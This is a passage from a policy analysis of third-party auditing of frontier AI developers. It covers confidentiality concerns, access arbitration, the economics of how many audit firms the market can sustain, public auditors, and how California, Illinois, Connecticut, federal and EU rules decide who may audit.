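Developers worry most about their secrets. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and that developers must protect training data and model weights. Before receiving sensitive material, assessors must also prove that they can handle it. Few people would object to some limit, but they disagree about who should decide what is necessary, because a developer that decides alone can exclude evidence that would embarrass it.

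An assessor on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the audit. Charnock and colleagues write that developers can issue their own laptops, log what assessors do, keep assessors away from unrelated work, and screen whatever leaves the building. On-site access can also be safer than remote access, where an attacker might steal the assessor's credentials, as happened to METR in March. For training data that is mainly sensitive in bulk, developers can reduce the risk further by handing over samples.

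Assessors might also take what they learn to a competitor. A cooling-off period would help. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strict enough rules, an assessor could be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

The legal objection is harder to answer, because an audit could become evidence against the developer that allowed it. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could do the same with an AI audit. Developers can avoid this risk by refusing audits while they are voluntary. Contracts can require the auditor to warn the developer of a legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but they can't remove the risk. A clause that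 lets the developer withdraw before publication would reassure it but would also let it suppress bad results. Compulsory audits would at least expose all developers to the same risk.

Tests on live systems can also set off false alarms or disrupt work. Developers can label the assessors' activity so that staff recognise it, although this takes some coordination.

These concerns justify strict control over what information leaves the developer's premises, but they are a weaker reason for letting the developer choose every interviewee. Confidentiality agreements and narrow redaction rights address the risk of staff revealing secrets unrelated to the audit, without giving the developer control over whom the auditor hears from.

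### Standard contracts and shared facilities

A standard contract would be the easiest improvement. OpenAI's four assessors have four different sets of terms, and a new firm would have to negotiate its own with a far richer company. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates, and say every agreement should cover access, the handling of information, independence, and legal protection. Legal protection would include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. A template would save a small firm legal fees and make it obvious when a developer offered a newcomer worse terms than an incumbent.

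Shared secure facilities would reduce the cost of protecting developers' data, which is hardest for small audit firms to bear. Other fields already use such controlled rooms. In US patent cases, experts inspect a company's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices, where each visit is logged and no copies may be taken away. Research centres that hold health data check results before researchers can take them out. In a similar AI facility, developers could supply models and records, and approved auditors could bring their own tests.

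Such a facility would not suit every audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that a copy of a developer's internal environment may be inaccurate and would need constant updating. METR found the faulty monitoring at Anthropic in the live system. A shared facility could let small firms test models and review records, but auditors would still need to work at the developer's office to examine internal safeguards.

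### An arbiter for disputed requests

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the final decision on access away from the developer. Before testing, the auditor would write a plan setting out its question, methods and the evidence it needs. The body that designates auditors would check that the requests were proportionate and vet the auditor's security. If the developer objected to a request, it would have to propose an alternative. If the two could not agree, a neutral arbitration authority would make a binding decision.

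Suppose an auditor wants six months of monitoring logs and the developer offers a sample of 1,000 entries. The arbiter might accept the sample for a claim about how often the monitor raises false alarms, but order the developer to provide the full logs for a claim that the monitor was never switched off. If the developer still withheld them, the auditor would report what it could not assess. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

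They would also give different readers different levels of detail. The developer and the designating body would get the full report, and regulators or courts could see it if the developer had to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of the audit's scope, result and limitations. This would protect secrets better than the detailed quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues want, but it would do less to build a new auditor's reputation, because outsiders would see little of the auditor's reasoning.

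The arbiter would need legal authority, because in a voluntary system a developer that lost a ruling could hire a more accommodating auditor next time.

### A legal right of access

A law could give approved auditors a right to access a developer's systems, but someone would have to approve each request. If the right were unlimited, 20 approved auditors could each demand the developer's staff time and secrets.

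Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. Kalkar and colleagues note that the researcher must also show that the request is necessary and proportionate. If the regulator agrees, it grants "vetted" status for that project and requires the platform to provide the data.

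The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that providing it would create serious risks to security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides, so a trade-secret objection can change how the researcher gets the data without automatically ending the request. Under the law, researchers may also get access through "data vaults", which let them work with sensitive data under controls on copying.

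Such a system takes time to build. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, but researchers could not use its procedure for requesting non-public data until October 2025, after the European Commission had written the detailed rules. A right of access also needs enforcement. The law separately entitles researchers to data that is already public on the platforms, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

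Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would need changes to work for frontier AI auditors. Most commercial audit firms would not qualify as research organisations, and the article provides data but no interviews or tests of live systems. Article 37 is closer to what auditors need because it requires platforms to give their annual auditors access to relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. But the platforms hire those auditors themselves. A similar rule for AI would improve audits by the firms that developers chose, but a new firm would still have no access unless a developer hired it or someone else assigned it the work.

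## How many auditors can a market with few clients support?

A right of access helps a new auditor only if it has enough paid work to stay in business. An audit firm has to pay for core staff, security and test development whether it does one audit a year or ten. A handful of developers may not provide enough work to cover those costs for more than two or three firms. In that case, easier admission rules would do little to bring in more auditors.

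### Break-even market size

Economists have studied a similar problem in small towns. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, counted the doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 American towns, mostly in the West. The average town had about 3,700 people. Each was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 or more, so most residents shopped locally.

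Bresnahan and Reiss estimated how many people a town needed before it had one firm in a trade, then two, and so on up to five. They didn't know the firms' costs or profits, but they could treat these populations as break-even market sizes because a firm opens only where it expects enough customers to cover its costs. A single tyre dealer or pharmacist needed about 500 people, and a single doctor or dentist needed 700 to 900.

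If doctors had the same costs and did not compete with each other, two would need twice as many people as one to break even. In one version of the estimates, two needed about four times as many people as one, three needed about 6.5 times as many, and four needed nearly nine times as many. The second doctor's arrival made by far the biggest difference, almost doubling the number of residents each doctor needed. A third raised that number by another 10%, and a fourth hardly changed it. Plumbers were an exception, because two needed only slightly more than twice as many people as one. In every other trade, profit per customer fell by 40–50% when a second firm entered, according to *Entry*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Ellison (2022).

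Competition is the most likely reason, but perhaps not the only one. Later entrants in most of the trades also seemed to have higher fixed costs, and Bresnahan and Reiss could not tell whether those firms were less efficient or faced barriers to entry. As a check, they phoned tyre dealers and asked for prices. Towns with three to five dealers had lower prices than towns with one or two, and the average difference between one dealer and five was about 8%. Prices in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many more dealers, were about 20% lower still, so even five dealers were not enough for full competition.

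If auditing works the same way, going from one auditor to three would affect fees much more than going from three to five. But the pattern doesn't hold in every trade. *Entry in Monopoly Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1990) found that a second dealer barely reduced margins in isolated car markets. Small towns also differ from frontier AI because a dentist has hundreds of patients and can lose any one of them without much harm, while an AI auditor would have only a few clients.

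The number of auditors working today also does not show how many could enter. Ellison points out that firms in a shrinking town may stay open because they have already paid their entry costs, even though no new firm would find it worthwhile to open there. Likewise, four established auditors might stay in a market even if a fifth would be unwise to enter it.

### An invented example

Two amounts determine how many auditors a market can support. The fixed cost is what a firm pays each year even if it audits nobody. The margin per audit is the fee minus the extra cost of doing that audit. A firm breaks even when:

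audits needed per firm = fixed cost / margin per audit

Multiplying by the number of firms gives the number of audits the whole market needs. The margin falls as firms enter because developers can make them compete on price. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Auditors in the market | Margin per audit | Audits needed a year if each firm's fixed cost is $4 million | Audits needed a year if it is $7 million |
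|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | $2 million | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | $1.5 million | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | $1.25 million | 12.8 | 22.4 |

If each firm has a fixed cost of $4 million a year, six audits a year can support two firms. Each does three audits and has $2 million left after fixed costs. If a third firm entered, each would do two audits at a lower margin and lose $1 million a year. Doubling demand to 12 audits a year makes room for only one more firm, because four firms would need 12.8 audits a year to break even.

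If new admission rules raise the fixed cost to $7 million by requiring more security and staff, six audits support only one firm. That firm makes a profit of $11 million a year, but no rival can profitably join it because two firms would each lose $1 million. High profits in this market would therefore not prove that it had room for another auditor. Developers would also pay $6 million more in margins for the six audits than they would with two firms.

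Bresnahan and Reiss mention one theory that the threat of a new rival can keep a monopolist's prices down. That threat would be weak here because most entry costs are sunk, so the incumbent could wait to cut its fees until a rival entered.

Real margins may be much lower than those in the example. Brundage and colleagues give a range for AAL-1 audits that tops out at $600,000. Even if a firm charged that much and the whole fee were margin, it would need seven of these audits a year to cover a fixed cost of $4 million. Margins of $2 million or $3 million are plausible only for much deeper audits.

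Donations also change how many firms the market can support. If donors paid $3 million of every firm's $4 million fixed cost, six audits would easily support four firms. But donors don't fund all firms equally, and a commercial newcomer has to compete with METR's free evaluations.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) calls the volume of audits "highly uncertain". Neither that paper nor the work by Brundage and colleagues provides measurements of how many audits developers would buy at each price, or of how auditors' costs vary with the number of audits they perform. Without this data, nobody can calculate how many frontier AI auditors the real market could support.

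### Why a bigger market may not hold more auditors

In the example, twice as many audits made room for one more firm. There might not be room for even that one if auditors compete by spending more on quality. The theory comes from *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007; first published in 1991), which covers 20 food and drink markets in six countries. Advertising and research cost a firm the same however many customers it has, so they pay off better in a bigger market. As the market grows, each firm spends more on them to outdo its rivals. This raises the cost of entry, and firms that can't match the spending merge or leave. The market can then grow a great deal without supporting more firms.

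Suppose demand in the invented example doubles from six audits to 12, and each auditor spends an extra $3 million a year on better tests in response, raising its fixed cost from $4 million to $7 million. Three firms would now need 14 audits to break even, so the market still supports only two.

Supermarkets seem to behave this way. Ellickson's *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?* identified 51 separate markets covering nearly all of the United States. Chains competed by investing in distribution systems that let them stock more products, and concentration stayed above a certain level even in the largest markets.

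Accounting is a closer comparison. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality Revisited*, Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic (2016) use Sutton's theory to explain why four firms dominate the auditing of company accounts. In their model, large firms compete by investing in training, standard audit programmes and advertising, while many small firms survive by offering a lower-quality service. They cite a 1996 study by Penno and Walther, which found that larger local audit markets in the United States were more concentrated. This fits the theory, but Sirois and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that each large firm dominates its own segment of the market and so has little need to outspend the others.

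Parts of frontier AI auditing fit Sutton's theory well. An auditor can use the same software for analysing transcripts, and often the same private tests, for several clients. Embedded assessments, which are done inside a developer, fit less well because they mostly take staff time, which an auditor can't use for two clients at once. Auditors that mainly do this work would therefore gain less from being large, which leaves more room for small firms.

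Competition on quality also requires clients who want better audits. Sirois and colleagues assume that the people who choose an accounting firm act in the interests of the company's shareholders. A developer might care more about whether an AI auditor is cheap, quick or discreet. Auditors would then have less reason to invest in better tests. The market might support more firms, but the audits would probably be worse.

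### How much depends on one client

Suppose six developers each buy one audit a year. An incumbent audits four of them, and a newcomer has won the other two. In the example with a fixed cost of $4 million, the newcomer earns $2 million from each client and breaks even. If one client leaves, the newcomer loses $2 million a year and will probably close.

The client can use this to demand a lower fee. In the short run, the newcomer is better off accepting any fee that covers the extra cost of the audit than losing the client. But a discount puts the newcomer below break-even, so accepting one may only delay its exit. The incumbent has more room to negotiate because it would still make a profit with three clients.

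The danger is greater if developers differ in size. To estimate how concentrated the AI industry is, Stein and colleagues assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. If audit work followed those shares, an auditor with half the work might get half its income from one developer. Losing that client would turn the example's $2 million profit into a $1 million loss.

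Auditors have some bargaining power too. If the law requires an audit and there are only two auditors, a developer that falls out with one has to use the other, unless a conflict of interest rules that one out as well. This mostly helps incumbents, because developers can still manage without a newcomer. Multi-year contracts would make a newcomer's income more secure once it had a client, but they would also make clients harder to win, since a developer under contract to one auditor could not switch to another.

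### Ways to make room for more auditors

More frequent audits are the most obvious solution. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Auditing six developers twice a year would take 12 audits, enough to support three firms in the example. But the three firms would still share only six clients, so each would have two instead of three, and losing one would halve its income and push it into a loss.

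The extra work might also earn less than a first audit. An auditor that already knows the company can do a follow-up faster, and the client will expect a lower fee. Automated monitoring is mostly a fixed cost because the auditor builds the software once and can adapt it for several developers. As in Sutton's theory, this would favour a few large suppliers.

Specialisation would reduce each firm's costs, and Stein and colleagues advise auditors to focus on one or two subfields. Suppose each audit in the example splits equally into security, governance and model testing. If fixed costs and margins also fall to a third, the six developers support two firms in each field. There are now six auditors instead of two, but a developer that wants a security audit still has only two to choose from. Developers would have more choice within each field if specialists' fixed costs fell by more than their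 margins.

Differences between specialists could still make entry easier. Bresnahan and Reiss tested whether later entrants needed many more customers than earlier ones, and car dealers were the exception. The fourth dealer in a town needed far more customers than the third, apparently because it was typically the town's second General Motors dealer and competed directly with the first. A new auditor with a skill that nobody else offers may need less auditing work to survive than one that copies METR.

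A specialist can't judge a whole company, so developers that want a full audit would need joint teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise. Joint teams can also share costs. If sharing computing and secure systems cut each firm's fixed cost from $4 million to $3 million, six audits would support three firms instead of two. However, three firms that always bid together give a developer only one option. A small subcontractor would gain experience and perhaps a reputation, but it would depend on the lead auditor for work. To keep the market open, the lead role should change between audits, and subcontractors should be free to join other teams.

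Auditors could also work for companies that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, as Vals AI and Gray Swan do. If such work covered $2 million of each auditor's fixed cost, six frontier AI audits would support three auditors. Unlike the other options, it would also add many more clients, so losing a developer would be less likely to close an auditor.

The savings would be smaller if the two kinds of work had little in common. Testing a bank's chatbot doesn't require the security needed to handle an unreleased model, and it teaches an auditor little about how developers train their models. Evidence from other trades is also weak. Bresnahan and Reiss considered whether side work explained why some trades could open in smaller towns, but plumbers, who probably had the best opportunities for side work, did not fit the expected pattern. Work for companies that use AI could keep a specialist in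 business between frontier AI audits, but the specialist would still have to pay to meet the extra requirements of frontier work.

### Public auditors

If all this still leaves room for only one or two private auditors, governments could do some of the audits themselves. A public auditor doesn't have to cover its costs from fees, so it can keep working even with only six audits a year. It also won't go out of business if a developer prefers someone else.

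Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, to work out which audits public bodies should do. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors do most of these tasks and public bodies check the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where possible harm was greater, the risks were less certain, the information was more sensitive, and claims were more expensive to verify. They were also more involved in industries with few companies.

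Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. They would leave simpler black-box tests and most governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. Some security audits would be exceptions because they involve information that could harm the public if leaked.

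When there are few developers, private auditors find it hard to earn a living, but a public body can manage the small number of audits. It would need help from private auditors if there were many more developers or models.

The division also makes sense because public provision is most useful where private auditors would struggle most to find other income. Many industries buy security and governance audits, so a firm can spread its costs over other clients. Far fewer organisations need someone to examine the internals of an unreleased frontier model.

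Stein and colleagues looked at who does the auditing in each industry but didn't assess how well the arrangement works. A pattern across nine cases can't show that public auditors would do better than private ones in AI.

Staffing would be a serious obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public auditor in a country like the United States would need hundreds of people, and that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen. They scaled staff numbers from other industries to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, aviation gave 600 to 900, and cybersecurity for nuclear power gave 1,250 to 2,000, though this last range is projected from only 40 people. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough approximations, and the range is too wide to set a budget. Even the lowest figure is at least twice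 METR's staff.

A public auditor would have to hire these people from the same small pool as private auditors and developers, and Stein and colleagues describe public bodies' resources as inflexible. They suggest keeping a list of accredited experts from universities and companies whom the public body could call on when demand rises. Such a list could help newcomers enter the market, because a ten-person security firm could work on one part of a public audit without persuading a developer to hire it or paying for a full frontier audit practice.

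Public provision could also leave private auditors with too little work. If a public body took over the model tests and halved the margin on each private audit, two firms with fixed costs of $4 million would need eight audits a year instead of four, so six audits would support only one firm. The firms could avoid this if they no longer needed the most expensive tests and security, which would lower their fixed costs. A government that wants several private auditors should therefore not require them to keep capabilities that only the public auditor uses.

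The division need not be permanent. In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies used what they learned from continued access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. A public AI auditor could support a similar shift by publishing its methods, where this was safe, and training outside specialists. That would reduce a newcomer's fixed costs, but the newcomer would still need enough clients to cover the rest.

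## Who may audit under the laws and codes adopted or proposed so far?

A law can help new auditors by requiring developers to buy audits and by stopping developers from deciding alone who is fit to do them. No American law adopted so far does both. Illinois only requires audits, and California only designates auditors. Two proposals in Congress would do both by requiring developers to buy audits and officially licensing auditors.

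Rules on who may audit are of four types. Registration creates an open list. Uncapped designation admits every applicant who qualifies, while capped designation limits the number of places, so a qualified applicant can still be rejected. A legal description only sets out the qualities an auditor must have, and the developer decides who has them.

| Rule | Type | Who decides | What an auditor must show | Cap on numbers | Must developers buy an audit? | From when |
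|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (law) | Open list | The state keeps the list | Contact details, methods and any accreditations | None | No | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 (law) | Designation | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, methods, independence | None | No | Rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Designation | Attorney General | Independence from the AI industry; rigorous methods | None known | No | Not enacted |
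| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Designation | Department of Commerce | Whatever a licence requires | None known | Yes, every six months | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Designation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Qualifications and conflict rules that the Center would write | None known | Yes, twice a year | Not enacted |
| Connecticut pilot (law) | Capped selection | Department of Consumer Protection | Expertise | Five | No | Passed in May 2026 |
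| EU AI Act, Article 92 (law) | Capped selection | European Commission | AI expertise, independence, objectivity | As many as the Commission appoints | No, the Commission orders the evaluation | August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Legal description | The developer | Competence and financial independence | None known | Yes, every year | 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Legal description | The developer | Expertise, evaluation skills, security, confidentiality | None | Signatories only, with exceptions | August 2025 |

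Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, only requires a state commission to study whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be feasible and useful, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

### An open list: California's registry

From 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That probably includes an audit of whether a large frontier developer follows its own published safety framework, because SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires such developers to comply with their frameworks. The definition probably does not cover tests of what a model can do.

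A firm registers by giving its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations, and a description of its services (500 words at most). It must also file a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains any claims it makes about accuracy. Nobody tests whether the procedure is adequate. The firm doesn't have to name its owners, clients or sources of income, so the public can't use the registry to check the firm's independence.

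The annual fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. If that cost were $400,000 a year, 20 registered auditors would each pay up to $20,000, but 400 would each pay up to $1,000. The registry will also cover auditors of ordinary business AI, so the fee is unlikely to keep anyone out of frontier work.

The conflict rules matter more than the fee. A registered auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count against it. It also may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety tests couldn't audit those tests, but it might still audit how the developer protects its model weights. This is easier on small firms than a rule that disqualified them for any past work for the client.

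The rules on staff are also fairly mild. A firm may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in it. In the earlier invented example, 200 people could lead a frontier AI audit, and a two-year ban covering only the audited developer left 50 of them available. If half of the ten people that ban excluded had left the developer more than a year ago, California's rule would raise the number available to at least 55. Auditors also may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban.

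Licensed accountants must register, but California treats them as meeting its rules on independence and audit reports if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. Other auditors answer to the agency, which can remove them from the registry after giving them notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. An accounting firm can therefore enter the market with compliance systems it already has, while a ten-person security firm must build them, including one for keeping records for ten years.

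Registration lets the security firm sell covered audits and put a registration number in its advertising. But the state will publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so even good work may not become known. Developers can still keep the firm out of the market by not hiring it.

### Designation of all who qualify: California's SB 813

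Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the designation criteria, and the procedures for suspending an IVO. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets no date for the first designation, although Kalkar and colleagues read the 2028 date as a deadline for IVOs to be designated.

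An applicant will have to submit evidence of its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge a developer reasonable market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result, but it can't rely on the developer for its operations or management.

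The law doesn't limit the number of IVOs or require a minimum size, years of experience or insurance. However, its criteria are only a minimum, so the agency could add such requirements in its rules, which haven't been written yet.

The security firm most needs to know whether it can apply as a specialist. The law refers to assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and doesn't mention separate designations for security, biology or governance. If the agency requires every IVO to cover all the main risks, it will exclude most small firms. Ohio's HB 628 is clearer. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would require rigorous methods only for the risks an applicant chooses to assess.

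Incumbents and developers are well placed to influence the criteria. The agency must consider existing standards, including those published by auditors and AI companies, so a document such as AEF-1 could become part of the criteria. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can consult auditors, but no seat is reserved for firms that want to enter the market. The criteria must, where practicable, match existing auditing standards, which accounting firms already know.

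An IVO can also lose its status. The agency's procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements in applications or audit reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. METR's stolen access key and misplaced data would presumably count as cybersecurity lapses. The law doesn't specify whether such incidents should lead to suspension or only a repair plan. Suspension would be most dangerous for a firm with no other source of income.

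Designation gives a newcomer an official judgement of its competence that didn't come from a developer, and it could show this to clients in other states too. But developers can still decline to hire it, and the law gives them only a weak reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

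Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more. The first version on AI would have given a developer a legal defence if a designated body had certified the model. The next would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing showed otherwise. Either would have made developers much keener to buy certificates, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law avoids the risk of developers seeking lenient certifiers, but it may leave designated auditors with little work.

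### The dispute over SB 813

Both sides argued mostly about a bill that has since changed. The July analysis *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a version in which a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, argued that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. It also thought a standing expert body could keep standards up to date, whereas technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked that the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would check whether AI systems achieved them.

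The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or would in practice bind companies. Legislators dropped the commission and the two sets of standards and gave the work to the agency and its working groups. This answers the objection about seven people, but the agency will still need expertise in all those fields.

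The change also removed a safeguard. Encode, an advocacy group, had asked that the Legislature appoint some of the commissioners so that no single branch had too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to give the Legislature two appointments. Under the final law, an agency in the Governor's administration decides who qualifies. A future governor who was hostile to outside testing, or close to a particular developer, could therefore make entry much harder.

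TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that companies would face different and perhaps incompatible rules in California, Ohio and Connecticut. This objection still applies, and it may be more serious for small auditors than for TechNet's members. Developers have lawyers who can follow three regimes, but a ten-person audit firm might have to apply three times, with different evidence each time. SB 813 encourages the reuse of reports and audits that meet similar requirements elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee recognition of another state's designation.

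In a letter opposing AB 1405, industry groups argued that auditors should be third parties who are also certified professionals, follow clear standards and face consequences for misconduct. They described today's AI auditing system as "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that California had failed to pass audit requirements mainly because it had no framework for deciding who may audit and under what standards. For example, legislators had removed a yearly outside audit from SB 53 before it became law.

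One view is that California should first establish who is qualified and then require audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction, although it would prefer a federal requirement. This order makes sense for developers, who won't have to hire auditors before standards exist. It is harder on new auditors, who must pay to qualify without knowing when, or whether, they will get work.

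### Licences in Ohio and Congress

Under Ohio's bill, introduced in December 2025, the state's Attorney General would grant voluntary licences to auditors and could revoke a licence if the auditor lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The rule on obsolete methods would push incumbents to keep improving, but a small firm might lose its licence because it couldn't afford new tests every few months. The bill requires independence from the AI industry as a whole, which could be stricter than independence from the company under audit. If officials read it that way, firms that earn money by helping other developers test their models might not qualify.

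The federal proposals would be much more valuable to a licensed newcomer because they would require large developers to hire an auditor. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs. The Center would set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, and could suspend or revoke licences. Each large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted documents, staff and records.

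Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would nearly remove the liability barrier for small firms. Careless auditors would also face little legal risk, so the Center would have to catch bad work itself.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* names Obernolte as a supporter of the bill and reports that another representative, Ted Lieu, had called for a committee vote. If either proposal covered six developers, it would create 12 audits a year, which was enough for three auditors but not four in the earlier invented example, where each firm had fixed costs of $4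 million.

Even then, a licence wouldn't guarantee work, because a developer could hire the same licensed incumbent every time. If the duty to buy audits began soon after the first few licences were issued, the firms holding them would win the first contracts, and later entrants would have to persuade developers to switch. The Great American AI Act would also override some state AI laws, so a firm that had paid to qualify in California might have to qualify again at the federal level.

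Anthropic published its own proposal in June, which would give developers six months after the law took effect to begin working with at least one qualified independent evaluator. The government would write standards for evaluators but would only explore a licensing system. Until such a system existed, someone, most likely the developer, would have to judge who was qualified. The proposal also includes money and other resources for new organisations that want to become evaluators, which would help a ten-person security firm more than a licence alone.

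### Capped selection: Connecticut and the European Commission

Connecticut's pilot lets the Department of Consumer Protection choose up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's own standards of risk and harm. (Kalkar and colleagues call the law HB 5222, but TechNet calls the pilot SB 5.) Companies take part voluntarily, and a company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives it some reason to pay for an assessment.

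A new firm that wins one of Connecticut's five places gains a lot, because it faces at most four officially approved rivals, while any firm ranked below fifth is excluded, however good it is. The cap makes sense for a pilot, since officials can watch five organisations more closely than fifty. But with so few places, cautious officials are likely to prefer organisations they already know. The places would also be for auditing AI systems in general, so Connecticut could fill all five without choosing anyone able to audit a frontier developer.

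A cap also does more harm if it becomes permanent. In a pilot, a rejected firm can improve and apply to the next scheme. If the same five IVOs kept their places for years, they would gain experience that would probably help them in a later selection. Reserving a place for a new firm, or replacing one IVO each year, would reduce this advantage.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, including members of the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The experts must have up-to-date expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

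This power has applied since August 2026. It removes the developer's veto, so a researcher whom no developer would invite could still examine a developer's model. The Commission can demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

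Article 92 won't support many audit firms, because it provides for evaluations when the Commission has a reason to order one, not every year. The independence rule may also exclude people whose firms earn fees from developers. This occasional work suits academics and nonprofit staff better than a company that needs steady income, though a few months of it could give a specialist experience and a reputation.

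### A legal description: Illinois and the EU Code of Practice

Illinois's SB 315 imposes the strongest duty to buy audits of any law adopted so far. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies, but the law names no body to decide who meets that description. The developer chooses the auditor, and officials could object only afterwards, if at all.

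This is the quickest way into the market for the security firm if it already knows someone at a developer. It needs no licence, so it could start as soon as the developer hired it. Without a contact, the firm has no application to file and no decision to appeal. A developer could call the firm incompetent simply because it is unknown, or hire a weak competitor and call that one competent.

Financial independence is also hard to define. The newcomer in the earlier example got half its income from each of its two clients. On a strict reading, it isn't financially independent of either developer, while a large consulting company with thousands of clients is. If rules use the strict reading to protect independence, the work could therefore go to the biggest firms. On a loose reading, almost any firm qualifies unless the developer owns it.

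Some other provisions help newcomers. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, written after the Illinois legislature had passed the bill, auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Their report must list the people involved, describe the methods and evidence, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary. A good report could earn a new firm a reputation with officials. But the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Since frontier AI has no settled standard, developers may feel safer with an accounting firm that can point to its profession's rules.

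The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes the evaluator in more detail. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves.

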